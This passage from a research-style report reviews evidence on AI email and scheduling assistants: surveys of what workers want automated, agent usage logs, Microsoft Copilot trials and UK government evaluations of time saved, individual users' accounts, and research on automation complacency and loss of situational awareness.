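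An earlier survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), asked 1,500 American workers how much they wanted tasks they had done in their jobs to be automated. It covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and workers gave their ratings after a short spoken interview about their jobs. For 46.1% of the tasks, the average rating was above the midpoint of a five-point scale from "not at all" to "entirely". The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

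Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much human involvement each task would need if an AI helped with it. Their scale runs from H1, where the agent does everything, to H5, where the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose H3, an equal partnership. AI experts answered the same question, and for 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

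Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments with clients a perfect 5.00, the highest rating of all 844 tasks. Logistics analysts gave contacting potential vendors about whether materials are available a 1.50, which tied for the lowest rating. Travel clerks were almost as reluctant to let AI contact customers about changed bookings (1.67).

Some workers want software to help them write to outsiders. Court clerks wanted help telling people when to appear in court (4.33), and compliance officers wanted help with letters about licensing decisions (4.25). Workers may be more willing to hand over these tasks because a court notice has fixed contents, whereas a call to a vendor can turn into a negotiation, and a customer with a cancelled flight may be upset. An email assistant handles both kinds of message, often in the same thread.

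However, these rankings are not very reliable. The survey included only ten tax preparers. More importantly, after Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. Two people with the same job can want different things from an assistant, so default settings based on average ratings will not suit many users.

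Some people hand over the work but insist on remaining responsible for it. For *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), Ulloa, Butler and colleagues surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft, who connect business goals and users' needs with the engineers' work. They also examined usage logs for 731 of them and interviewed 15. Among those who didn't supervise staff, 62% used generative AI daily or almost daily. Microsoft sells these tools and encourages employees to use them, so the figure is probably higher than in the profession as a whole.

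The paper's subtitle quotes the limit, "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors." Under this principle, a manager could let AI draft a product plan but would still be accountable for its contents. When deciding what to delegate, the managers also considered whether a task was central to their professional identity and how colleagues would react. A manager might therefore keep a task that AI could do well because it is the part of the job that requires their expertise.

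Ulloa and colleagues define delegation as handing over both a task and responsibility for its outcome. By that definition, many of these managers use AI heavily without fully delegating to it. The distinction between task and responsibility matters for email because recipients normally hold the sender to what a message says, even if someone else or an AI wrote it.

### What usage records show

People's stated desire for automation is a poor guide to their use of AI. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with records from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. This may be partly because some of those occupations are small, and a small profession produces few chats even if its members are keen.

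Another reason is that people can delegate only what the available tools can do. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) estimated the adoption of agents in different occupations from configuration files on GitHub. Adoption was higher in better-paid occupations, but occupations that require at least a master's degree had lower adoption than those that require a bachelor's. Adoption was more closely related to whether current AI tools could handle an occupation's tasks than to wages or education. Low use of email agents in 2025 could therefore mean that people didn't want them, or that few good ones existed.

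The largest study of general-purpose agents covers Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can operate websites. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) classified the requests that a random sample of 100,000 agent users made between July 9 and October 22, 2025. Five of the six researchers worked at Perplexity, the AI company that makes Comet.

Productivity tasks made up 36% of requests, but this category covers nine kinds of work, two of which are email and calendar management. Yang and colleagues list the kinds of request that exceeded 5% of the total, and neither is on the list, so the two together probably made up no more than about a tenth. Help with courses (13%) and shopping for goods (9%) were more common. Only 30% of requests were for professional use. Counting requests also suits a browser agent better than an always-on assistant, because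 a single instruction to watch a mailbox can lead to months of work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts actions instead of requests. Nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls it analysed, which customers' agents made through Anthropic's interface for developers, were for software engineering. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, describes software as a field where people can check AI output comparatively easily, which is a likely reason for its large share. The closest category to email and scheduling in Anthropic's data is back-office automation. It accounted for 9.1% of calls, according to Cosmic, a software company that summarised Anthropic's chart, and presumably includes plenty of office work unrelated to email.

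Two of the examples in Anthropic's study resemble the work of an AI chief of staff. One group of agents monitored email and alerted staff to urgent business messages, and another sent meeting reminders to participants. On a ten-point scale, they scored 7.5 and 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk. Claude assigned these scores by looking at one action at a time, so the low risk score doesn't account for alerts that an agent should have sent but didn't, which are one of the main dangers of automated triage.

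Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. That suggests agents seldom wrote to outsiders, though counting actions understates how many tasks involved such an email. If an agent searched and read forty times before sending each email, sending would make up only about 2% of its actions, even though every task ended with an email.

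Neither study can therefore show how many people let an assistant sort their mail, how many send its drafts, and how many let it write to others unsupervised. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, notes the same gap for agents in general. Researchers have tracked the fields in which people use agents, but they have little evidence on how much those agents take actions rather than gather or analyse information.

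### Siegler's inbox

In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) explains that before he handed over his inbox to an AI agent, he cleared it every day by "snoozing" messages, which hides them until later. He was probably spending more time managing email than answering it.

He now gets a morning summary from each of Muse, Dots and Duet, covering the news he missed overnight and the important items in his inbox. In Muse he also built a page that lists the messages he needs to answer, with deadlines and a link for replying to each. The page also shows which replies he is waiting for before he can continue with other work, although he never explicitly asked for this feature. He has since found Duet the most useful of the three for this.

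At first Siegler didn't trust the assistants' choice of messages and kept checking the inbox himself. A few months later he is comfortable leaving it to them because he finds them very good at separating important messages from noise and spam. The change was quick, since Muse had been on general release for eleven weeks when he published the account on November 25.

His attitude to writing has not changed. The assistants offer drafts without being asked, and he always turns them down, though he doesn't think they are bad. He wants to know what a message tells people in his name and what it might commit him to, but he finds reviewing drafts tedious. An approval step wouldn't solve this, since he would still have to review them.

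Siegler's division between sorting and writing isn't clean, because a message the assistant leaves off his list gets no reply, and people draw conclusions from silence. He jokes that anyone who hasn't heard from him should blame the agent. He still controls every sentence sent under his name, but because he has stopped checking the assistant's selection, he no longer sees every decision not to reply and has fewer chances to find out when one is wrong.

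### An agent that files complaints

*What My AI Agent Did for Me This Week (That Wasn't Coding)*, a skerritt.blog diary of two weeks in August 2026, describes someone who delegates much more. The blogger runs a personal agent with software called Hermes. Student Finance England, a public body that handles student loans, had sent a letter promising a refund, but its website showed none. The agent worked out that the refund should be roughly £2,000, found the complaints address, sent a formal complaint and began checking daily for a reply. The blogger told it to handle the matter until the money arrived.

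The agent also took on a dispute with the bicycle-hire company Lime over a parking warning. It sent friends regular updates about the blogger's flight and, with the blogger's approval, registered a new home for local tax, energy and water.

Even this blogger reviews some messages before they go out. When the agent submits a contract, complaint or WhatsApp message, a tool the blogger built reports it as sent but holds it for a final check. The complaint to Student Finance England may have passed through this tool. The blogger also gives the agent access only to accounts holding small amounts of money, and keeps it out of the password manager.

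The recipients may explain much of the difference between these two users. A complaint to a public body follows a familiar form, and the blogger has no personal relationship with whoever reads it. Siegler's correspondents are more likely to know him, and a clumsy reply could harm those relationships. The ratings that Shao and colleagues collected fit this explanation, since workers welcomed help with official notices but not with calls to vendors. Two users and a handful of survey items are too little evidence to establish this explanation, but they suggest that "writing email" is too broad a category for a permission setting. A user might let an assistant chase refunds unsupervised and still want to write every message to a colleague personally.

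### Does sorting come before speaking?

Siegler let the assistant sort his mail and checked its work less and less over time. He has not started to let it write for him, and nothing in his account suggests that he is close to doing so. His account therefore supports only the first half of the progression that people who write about these assistants often assume, in which users hand over sorting first and writing later.

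Many people probably had a language model draft their messages before they let one sort their mail. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which help with writing was among the main uses of ChatGPT, and a person can ask a chatbot for a draft without giving it access to a mailbox. Sorting mail requires much broader access. But Gmail was ranking messages in 2010, long before it could write a passable reply, so the order in which people delegate tasks depends partly on which features companies release first.

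People may let an assistant send messages without review only after they have used it for a while. The best evidence that experience matters comes from programming. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action in advance.

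These figures compare people with different amounts of experience rather than following individuals over time. The users in the approval data signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been willing to grant the agent more freedom from the start, while more cautious people may have used it less or given up.

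The habit of stepping in may not carry over to email either. A programmer can watch the agent work and run the code, but someone who has handed over an inbox sees nothing to interrupt when the assistant leaves out a message without telling them. When the assistant sends mail, the user may first learn of a mistake from the recipient's reply.

Yang and colleagues found that over fifteen weeks, requests to Comet's agent shifted from travel and entertainment towards productivity, learning and careers. But a person can move from travel to email without giving the agent any more authority. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 newcomers tried real agents, but researchers chose the tasks and each session lasted an hour. Neither study follows the same people as they decide how much of their email to hand over. Wheeler and colleagues call for long-term research on whether people keep the same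 limits after an assistant succeeds or fails.

### Recording what people actually delegate

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) proposes a way to collect the missing evidence. It builds on an experiment with 56 participants from the Politecnico di Milano, mostly computer science and engineering students. The participants watched short videos, inspected answers presented as an AI's, and chose how they would handle a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI but verify its work in 58.7% of cases, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in 12.2%.

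Even when participants rated their trust as high, they declined to delegate fully 79.3% of the time. Willingness to delegate rose during the session without a matching rise in trust. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation grew by a factor of 1.22 with each task, or about 3.3 between the first task and the seventh. The estimate is imprecise, and the participants may have become tired. Their choices also had no consequences, because nobody actually handed over the next task.

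Chiatti and colleagues therefore want to record *enacted delegation*, meaning what people hand over and take back while they work. For each task, the record would have three parts:

D = (s, o, r)

Here s is the scope of what the person hands over, o is their oversight afterwards, and r is recovery, which covers whether they notice a problem and take back control. Researchers would also record the time pressure, how competent the person thinks the AI is, and how much is at stake.

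Suppose the project manager lets her assistant sort 60 emails but not reply to them, which sets the scope. For oversight, she opens ten of the messages the assistant set aside. She finds the supplier's order form among them, moves it back to the inbox and corrects the rule that hid it, which is recovery. If she opens only three of the hidden messages a month later, and none the month after that, her oversight shrinks while the scope stays the same. Siegler made the same kind of change. A log of permission settings would not show it, because he could stop checking his inbox without changing any setting.

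The method is still a proposal, and Chiatti and colleagues plan to try it first on students answering questions about recorded lessons. An email version would need to distinguish drafts the user reads carefully from drafts they only open, and to count checks made outside the assistant, such as looking at the inbox on a phone. It would also need to track people who disconnect their mailbox after a bad experience. If they drop out of the data, the remaining users will appear to grow more trusting over time even if their trust hasn't changed.

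## Do these assistants save working time?

An AI assistant can save an office worker an hour or two of email time a week, but time in meetings hardly changes. The best evidence is a randomised trial of Microsoft Copilot, which summarises threads and drafts replies on request. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms recruited the workers and gave Copilot to a random half of them for up to six months. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft.

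Microsoft's software logged when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents, so the results don't depend on users' own estimates of the time they saved. But the researchers couldn't see what people wrote, so they couldn't tell whether the emails got better or worse.

### Being offered Copilot and using it

Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers offered Copilot then spent 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, a fall of about 11%. This average includes the 10% who never opened Copilot, and the typical licence holder used it in only about four weeks out of ten. The 1.3-hour figure is the relevant one for an employer deciding whether to buy licences, because some employees will always ignore a new tool.

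Dillon and colleagues also estimated the saving for regular users, meaning people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Simply comparing them with everyone else would be misleading, since people who take to a new tool may differ in other ways. The researchers relied on the random assignment instead. In simplified form, the calculation is:

saving per regular user = saving per person offered Copilot ÷ rise in the share of regular users due to the offer

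Regular users saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. The average saving among all workers offered the assistant was 1.3 hours, which implies that the offer turned about 36% of them into regular users (1.3 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.36).

The estimate of 3.6 hours is probably too high because this method attributes the whole saving to regular users. Someone who used Copilot in a third of the weeks probably saved some time too. A November 2025 revision of the paper estimates a saving of two hours a week for a broader group, the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot in the second half of the trial.

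People with Copilot replied to about as many threads as before, and about as quickly. They opened fewer emails, probably because they read summaries instead. This makes the time saving less certain, because the logs counted email time from when someone opened a message until they left it and opened no other for 15 minutes. The logs may not have counted all the time people spent reading Copilot's summaries of unopened messages.

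Regular users also spent about 50 fewer minutes a week on email outside working hours. During the working day, they gained nearly four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes. Dillon and colleagues call this "concentration time", but the blocks can include meetings.

### Why meetings took as long as before

Workers used Copilot most often in Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting software, where it can transcribe a meeting and list what people agreed to do. Yet their time in scheduled meetings stayed at just over five hours a week.

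Dillon and colleagues think the difference is that one person can change how they handle email, while changing a meeting takes several people. The project manager can start reading summaries of her mail without telling anyone. She can't cut the budget review to 20 minutes just because Copilot will take the notes, since the other attendees have their own reasons for wanting an hour. The trial provides slight support for this explanation. People can decide alone to join a meeting late or leave early, and the share of meetings where they did so rose by half a percentage point from 31%.

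*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, suggests another explanation. If transcripts and summaries make meetings more useful, people may move more work into them, such as brainstorming, and use up the time they save. That should have changed the mix of meetings, but Dillon and colleagues found no change in time spent in recurring meetings, and the increase in large meetings came mostly in the first month, when many firms were probably training people to use Copilot. This evidence favours the first explanation but isn't conclusive.

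Workers whose close colleagues also had Copilot didn't change their meetings more than other workers did. This is only weak evidence against coordination being the obstacle, because even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had access on average. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a whole team has an assistant and agrees to work differently.

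The same limit applies to an assistant that arranges meetings. It can save its user the six emails needed to find a time, but the meeting still lasts an hour. People may even book more meetings if booking becomes effortless.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The UK's Government Digital Service reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that civil servants in a government trial saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 working days a year. Twelve organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 employees for the last three months of 2024, and 7,115 of them answered a survey near the end.

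The figure is an average of people's own estimates of the time they saved across all kinds of work. Respondents chose from ranges that started at "none or less than 5 minutes" and ended at "more than an hour", so they could not report that Copilot had slowed them down. The Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. There was no comparison group, and the respondents were probably keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. Only 2% of them had never used it, while about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous month.

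The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, ran its own evaluation and reached a more cautious conclusion in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It asked its 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week and analysed 300 of the diaries. For each use of Copilot, people recorded how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

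They also recorded whether they had used the result and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If either answer was no, the department counted the time as a loss. The table shows how these deductions changed the average hours saved per task.

| Task | Diary entries | First estimate | After deducting unused results | After also deducting extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
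| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Summarising emails and other messages | 152 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Writing an email | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The last column may understate the assistants' benefit. A meeting summary that nobody would otherwise have written counts only as a loss, even if five people found it useful. The scheduling result is also based on only 14 entries. Still, the deductions remove more than half of the total saving across all tasks.

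Multiplying the adjusted savings by the number of entries for each task gives about two hours per person per week, or roughly 25 minutes a day, which is close to the cross-government figure. The time savings in the two evaluations are therefore more similar than their conclusions suggest, and the evaluations differ mainly in their interpretation of those savings.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that people were getting more done. It consulted six colleagues without Copilot as a control group, and they hadn't noticed any improvement in the people who had it. Some users said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, while others attended training or took a walk at lunchtime. The department collected little data on productivity, so its findings are weak evidence that nothing changed. The Government Digital Service couldn't establish how people used the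 saved time either, but it put the 26 minutes at the top of its findings.

Writing and summarising emails saved each diarist about 13 minutes a week, roughly a tenth of the overall saving. This is far below the 1.3 hours that Dillon and colleagues measured, partly because each diarist recorded only about one such use a week. People may also forget to write down small uses, and one summary can save them from opening several emails later.

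The department also timed a few people at work, and the results cast doubt on the self-reported savings. Three people with Copilot took an average of 7 minutes 30 seconds to write a short email to senior staff, while two people without it took 7 minutes 43 seconds. The diarists reported saving about 12 minutes per email, which is longer than the whole task took without Copilot. Assessors who didn't know which emails involved Copilot rated the Copilot emails higher for quality, at 4.7 out of 5 against 3.5. Five people are too few to establish either result, and some of the diarists' emails were no doubt longer. But the comparison suggests that people may feel they have saved time when Copilot has made the email better or the writing easier.

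A longer trial also relied on self-reported outcomes. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave Copilot to 3,549 staff from October 2024 to March 2025 and surveyed users and non-users. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day.

### Logs that show more email

Some logged data suggest the opposite of what the randomised trial found. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) compares the activity of 10,584 people at 376 companies in the 180 days before and after they began using AI tools. Time spent on email rose by 104%, and time on chat and messaging rose by 145%. AI users' focused time fell by 23 minutes a day, while non-users' barely changed.

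ActivTrak sells software that monitors how employees spend their time, so it has a commercial interest in its report's conclusion that companies need better data on how AI changes work. Its numbers may still be right, but comparing people before and after they adopt a tool, or adopters with other people, can't show that the tool caused any difference. For example, someone who moves into a busier job may start using AI and send more email because of the new job.

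The increase is so large that something other than AI probably explains much of it. ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) reports that 57% of employees spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or about five minutes a day. That is enough time to produce several long emails, but it is hard to see how it could double the time a typical person spends on email. ActivTrak also found that every category of work it measured grew by at least 27%. Unless those categories cover only a small part of the day, people would have had to work much longer hours, yet the average workday in its full dataset got nine minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025.

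ActivTrak's later figures, by contrast, link heavy AI use to a shorter workday. In *Moving Beyond the Hype*, Altemus (2026) analysed 120,620 people at 1,009 organisations up to the middle of 2026. The heaviest AI users had an average workday of 6 hours 46 minutes, 19 minutes shorter than that of moderate users. Altemus presents this as evidence that heavy use makes work more efficient, but the heaviest users made up only 2% of the workforce and may have had jobs with shorter hours to begin with.

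Dillon and colleagues' result is the more reliable guide to one worker's email time, because Copilot was assigned at random. But their study could miss an increase in new threads, because it counted replies to incoming threads rather than new messages and compared people within the same firm. If Copilot users started more threads, colleagues in both groups would have received them, so the comparison would have largely missed the extra reading. The later section on other people covers that extra reading.

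### A weekly time budget

An assistant saves someone time overall if it cuts more minutes from sorting and drafting than they spend setting it up, reading what it produces, checking for omissions and correcting its mistakes. Most people seem to accept some of this checking as part of the job. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 86% of AI users said they treat AI output as a starting point rather than a final answer.

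Suppose the project manager receives 300 emails a week and the assistant's sorting saves her six seconds on each. It also drafts 30 replies a week. Each draft takes a minute to read, and each one she uses saves three minutes of writing. She spends five minutes a day checking the mail the assistant set aside, and each mistake takes ten minutes to fix. Setting up the assistant takes two hours in the first month, and updating its rules takes ten minutes a week after that. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

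| Minutes per week | First month | Later, 20 drafts used | Later, 12 drafts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Writing saved by drafts | +60 | +60 | +36 |
| Reading the drafts | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Checking mail set aside | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Fixing mistakes | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| Set-up and rules | −30 | −10 | −10 |
| **Net saving** | **−15** | **+15** | **−9** |

In the first month, the manager loses an hour. If she then uses 20 drafts a week, she recovers that hour over the next four weeks and saves time from the ninth week on. She breaks even for the week at 15 drafts, half of those the assistant writes, so if she uses only 12, she never recovers the hour.

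Drafting alone saves time at a lower rate of use. Each draft takes one minute to read and saves three if she uses it, so drafts save time overall if she uses more than a third of them. If she uses 12 out of 30, they save six minutes a week, which is less than the rest of the checking and upkeep takes. She would do better to keep the assistant and drop some of the work around it, for example by asking for drafts only on routine threads.

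Two more ten-minute mistakes a week would also turn the gain of 15 minutes into a loss of five. The Department for Business and Trade's scheduling entries show a real net loss. The first estimate was that Copilot neither saved nor added time, so the results that people didn't use pushed the average below zero.

The department didn't subtract training time from its estimate of the time Copilot saved. People who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it. At the rate the diarists saved time, recovering those two hours would take about a week, or more than nine weeks if only the time saved on email is counted. An assistant that relies on written rules, like Villanueva's, can need even more preparation.

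The quickest way for the manager to improve the budget is to stop checking the mail the assistant set aside, which raises her weekly saving from 15 minutes to 40. Siegler did much the same when he stopped going back to his inbox. But if one missed email takes two hours to put right, missing one about every five weeks cancels the extra 25 minutes a week. She would see the 25 minutes every week and the two hours only occasionally, so the saving would feel larger than it is. The time that careful approval takes raises a similar problem, which a later section covers.

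### Assistants that start work unprompted

None of these trials tested an always-on assistant such as Muse, Dots or Duet. These products are so new that a six-month trial started at Muse's public launch would not end until March 2027. Any figure for the time they save is therefore either extrapolated from older tools or based on a user's own impression.

There are two reasons to expect larger savings from these assistants. First, the user doesn't have to remember to ask for help. That would have mattered in Dillon and colleagues' trial, where the typical licence holder didn't use Copilot in more than half of the weeks. Second, language models have improved greatly since 2024. Better models should write more usable drafts and make fewer mistakes, and either change could turn a net loss of time into a net saving.

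An assistant that acts unprompted also produces more unrequested work, which someone has to look at. Siegler turns down every draft, so each one wastes a little of his time. Other unrequested work can be useful, such as Muse's list of the replies he is waiting for. The Department for Business and Trade's method would count time spent on an extra task like that as a loss, so a fair trial would need to assess whether unrequested work was useful as well as how long people spent on it.

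People have to agree to shorten their meetings, and better models won't remove that obstacle. A trial that gave assistants to whole teams at random, and compared those teams with teams that had none, could test whether people with assistants agree to shorter meetings. It would also capture much of the extra email that teammates send one another, which a comparison between individuals can miss.

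## What happens to users' attention and understanding?

People who let an assistant sort their mail can work longer without interruption, but they may know less about what is going on around them and check the assistant's choices less carefully over time. The project manager used to glance at all 60 of her overnight emails. Now she reads the twelve her assistant picked and a few lines about the rest, so she has to judge its selection without seeing most of the messages.

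Other office work is changing in a similar way. When AI produces the material, people still set objectives, plan, choose and combine outputs, and evaluate the result, according to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026). Their mix of tasks may stay the same, though. In a large field experiment the paper cites, AI saved knowledge workers time without detectably changing that mix. The manager still deals with the supplier and prepares for the budget review, but she has read less of the correspondence about either.

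### Interruptions avoided and interruptions added

TechRadar's *'I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went'* describes how the reviewer Eric Hal Schwartz connected a Gmail account to ChatGPT in September 2026 and stopped checking email. ChatGPT could monitor all incoming email, but it could interrupt Schwartz only when a message created an actual obligation, and it then had to suggest a response and have a draft ready. The experiment is a good example of what users want from these assistants, though one reviewer's experience can't show how well this works for other people.

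Schwartz wanted to escape compulsive checking, which an assistant can't prevent by holding back notifications. *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) summarises observations of office workers by Gloria Mark and colleagues. The average time people spent on one screen before switching fell from about 150 seconds in 2004 to 47 seconds between 2016 and 2020, and people started about 49% of the switches themselves. If that is still true, even a perfect filter would leave about half of the switches unless the user trusted it enough to stop looking. The figures cover all kinds of switching, so they don't show how much of the problem is email. But regular Copilot users in Dillon and colleagues' trial had longer stretches without email, so some of the checking can be avoided.

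An assistant also adds interruptions, such as alerts, questions and finished drafts. There may be fewer of these than the notifications they replace, but each can take more thought. The manager can dismiss a newsletter in a second. If the assistant asks whether to move the budget review to Thursday, she has to remember who is coming and what else is happening that day, and she may have to read a thread that the assistant has been handling. Suppose she used to get 20 notifications that took 10 seconds each, and now gets four questions that take a minute each. She is interrupted far less often but spends 40 seconds more in total.

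### More work in the same day

People may also fill any time they gain with more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a 200-person US technology company with broad access to generative AI. Ye was regularly on site, watched people work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews.

In an interview with Laura Counts of the university's business school, Ye describes three ways work became more intense. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work spread into former breaks. They also did several things at once, running AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. They often did these things without being asked.

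Employees described working with AI as exciting in the moment, but some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. A survey that asked only how helpful the last prompt had been would have missed this strain. Ye suggests that teams save up AI output that isn't urgent and protect time for focused work, so that people don't react to each result as it appears.

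Observing people for eight months gives stronger evidence of what they do than a questionnaire. But the study had no comparison group, so employees might have taken on more work for other reasons, such as company growth or fear of losing their jobs. Interviews also can't establish how many hours people worked or whether their judgement suffered. In Dillon and colleagues' logs, by contrast, regular Copilot users spent less time on email outside working hours. Both findings can be true, because at the time Copilot acted only on request, and the logs measured email rather than all work.

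A smaller study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), also found that software developers rated both their productivity and their mental load higher on tasks where they used AI. The 22 developers recorded 445 of their ordinary work tasks, 120 of which involved AI. They may simply have used AI for harder tasks, and the ratings can't separate that from any strain the tool caused.

### Messages that need no reply

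Schwartz's rule hides messages that create no obligation, but people can learn a lot from those messages. For example, a colleague might copy the manager into a thread where the supplier mentions moving to a new warehouse. She doesn't need to act or reply, but if she has read it and a delivery is late three weeks later, she can guess the reason and ask about the warehouse.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes similar knowledge among people who run industrial plants and calls it "working storage". An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps in mind predictions and decisions about it, which are more useful than the raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Someone who has only been watching an automated plant doesn't have this knowledge, so if they have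 to take over quickly, they must act on very little information.

The manager has an advantage over the plant operator because she can usually search her mailbox or ask the assistant before she acts. But she has to know that there is something to look for. Once the delivery is late, she can ask why, but she is much less likely to ask about warehouses before she promises a client a delivery date.

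People also skim or skip much of their mail, so a good summary might leave some of them better informed than before. Bainbridge's plants are only an analogy, and we can't use them to tell how much knowledge an email user loses. A direct test would give a mail-summarising assistant to one of two groups with similar jobs, then quiz both groups about their own projects a few months later.

### Can an assistant know what matters today?

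An assistant could avoid some of this loss by identifying which routine messages will turn out to matter. Engst's objection in TidBITS applies here too, because the assistant can't identify those messages if their importance changes daily and only the user knows when.

One reply to Engst's objection is that the assistant can learn, as a human assistant does. If the manager mentions that she may replace a supplier, an assistant with memory can infer that a competitor's brochure is now worth showing her. If it shows her the wrong brochure, she can correct it. Engst's experience also suggests that his objection isn't specific to AI. He and his wife once hired a human assistant, and the arrangement failed for many of the same reasons. Yet many executives rely on human assistants.

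Memory helps only with circumstances that the user mentions or that leave a trace in the connected accounts. Correction has the gap that Tang and colleagues identified in user feedback. The manager can complain about unimportant messages that the assistant shows her but not about important ones it hides, so an assistant that learns from her complaints will learn to show her less. Memory and correction can answer Engst's objection in principle, but correction would work only if the user looked at some of the hidden mail.

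### Why people stop looking

Checking the mail an assistant has hidden is dull, and gets duller as the assistant improves. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Bainbridge explains why this is so hard to avoid. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody must notice when an alarm has stopped working, and operators don't monitor a system well if it has behaved acceptably for a long time. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

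In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. That describes most people who would want an AI chief of staff, who delegate their email because they have too much else to do.

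Even a careful user might learn little from checking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant hides 40 messages a day and is wrong about one in 200. The manager opens ten of the hidden messages at random each day. After 20 working days, the assistant has hidden 800 messages, about four of them wrongly. The manager has opened 200 and would on average have found one mistake, but there is a 37% chance that she has found none (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). She could then reasonably conclude that the checks are a waste of time, although the assistant is still hiding about one important message a week.

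A user who stops checking her assistant's work may be right to do so if a missed message would set her back only a few minutes. She is being complacent if she has no idea how much harm the assistant's mistakes do and takes the absence of complaints as proof that there are no mistakes. Siegler's account of no longer going back to his inbox could fit either description.

### From the control room to the inbox

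Research on cockpits and control rooms applies only partly to email. The half-hour limit on vigilance applies to continuous watching, but someone can check an inbox for five minutes and leave. Email users also rarely have to take over within seconds, so losing quick manual skills matters much less for them than for pilots.

Bainbridge's broader argument has held up better outside industrial plants. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited it through case studies in three fields that depend on technology. Systems had become faster and more reliable, but the problems remained, and cloud computing had added new ones. Case studies can't show how common the problems are, but these studies make it less likely that the problems were peculiar to 1980s control rooms.

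Some errors are harder to notice in an inbox than in a control room. A plant that drifts far enough from its target will eventually set off an alarm or stop, so the operators will know that something went wrong. If an assistant hides an invitation to speak at a conference, the organiser may ask someone else. The manager then never finds out, and she trusts the assistant as much as before. Some omissions do come to light, because a sender who needs a reply, such as a supplier waiting for a signed order form, will write again or call. The omissions that go unnoticed are therefore mostly messages that nobody follows up, such as a tentative offer or an early hint that a colleague is unhappy.

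Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously", which is difficult when the failure is a missing message. Designers have often suggested keeping operators alert by giving them more to notice, but Bainbridge warns against using artificial failures for this, because operators would then stop trusting the system. An email assistant could avoid that problem by showing its user a few of the messages it has hidden each day, picked at random and labelled as a sample. The manager's ten daily checks would then take less effort, though she would still have to read the messages properly.

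### Confidence and critical thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, found a pattern in office work that resembles complacency. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They first explained critical thinking with examples such as checking the tone of a generated email. Each person then described three real tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one, which produced 936 usable examples.

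People reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. With each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, the odds that they reported critical thinking fell by about half. With each extra point of confidence in their own ability, the odds rose by about 30%.

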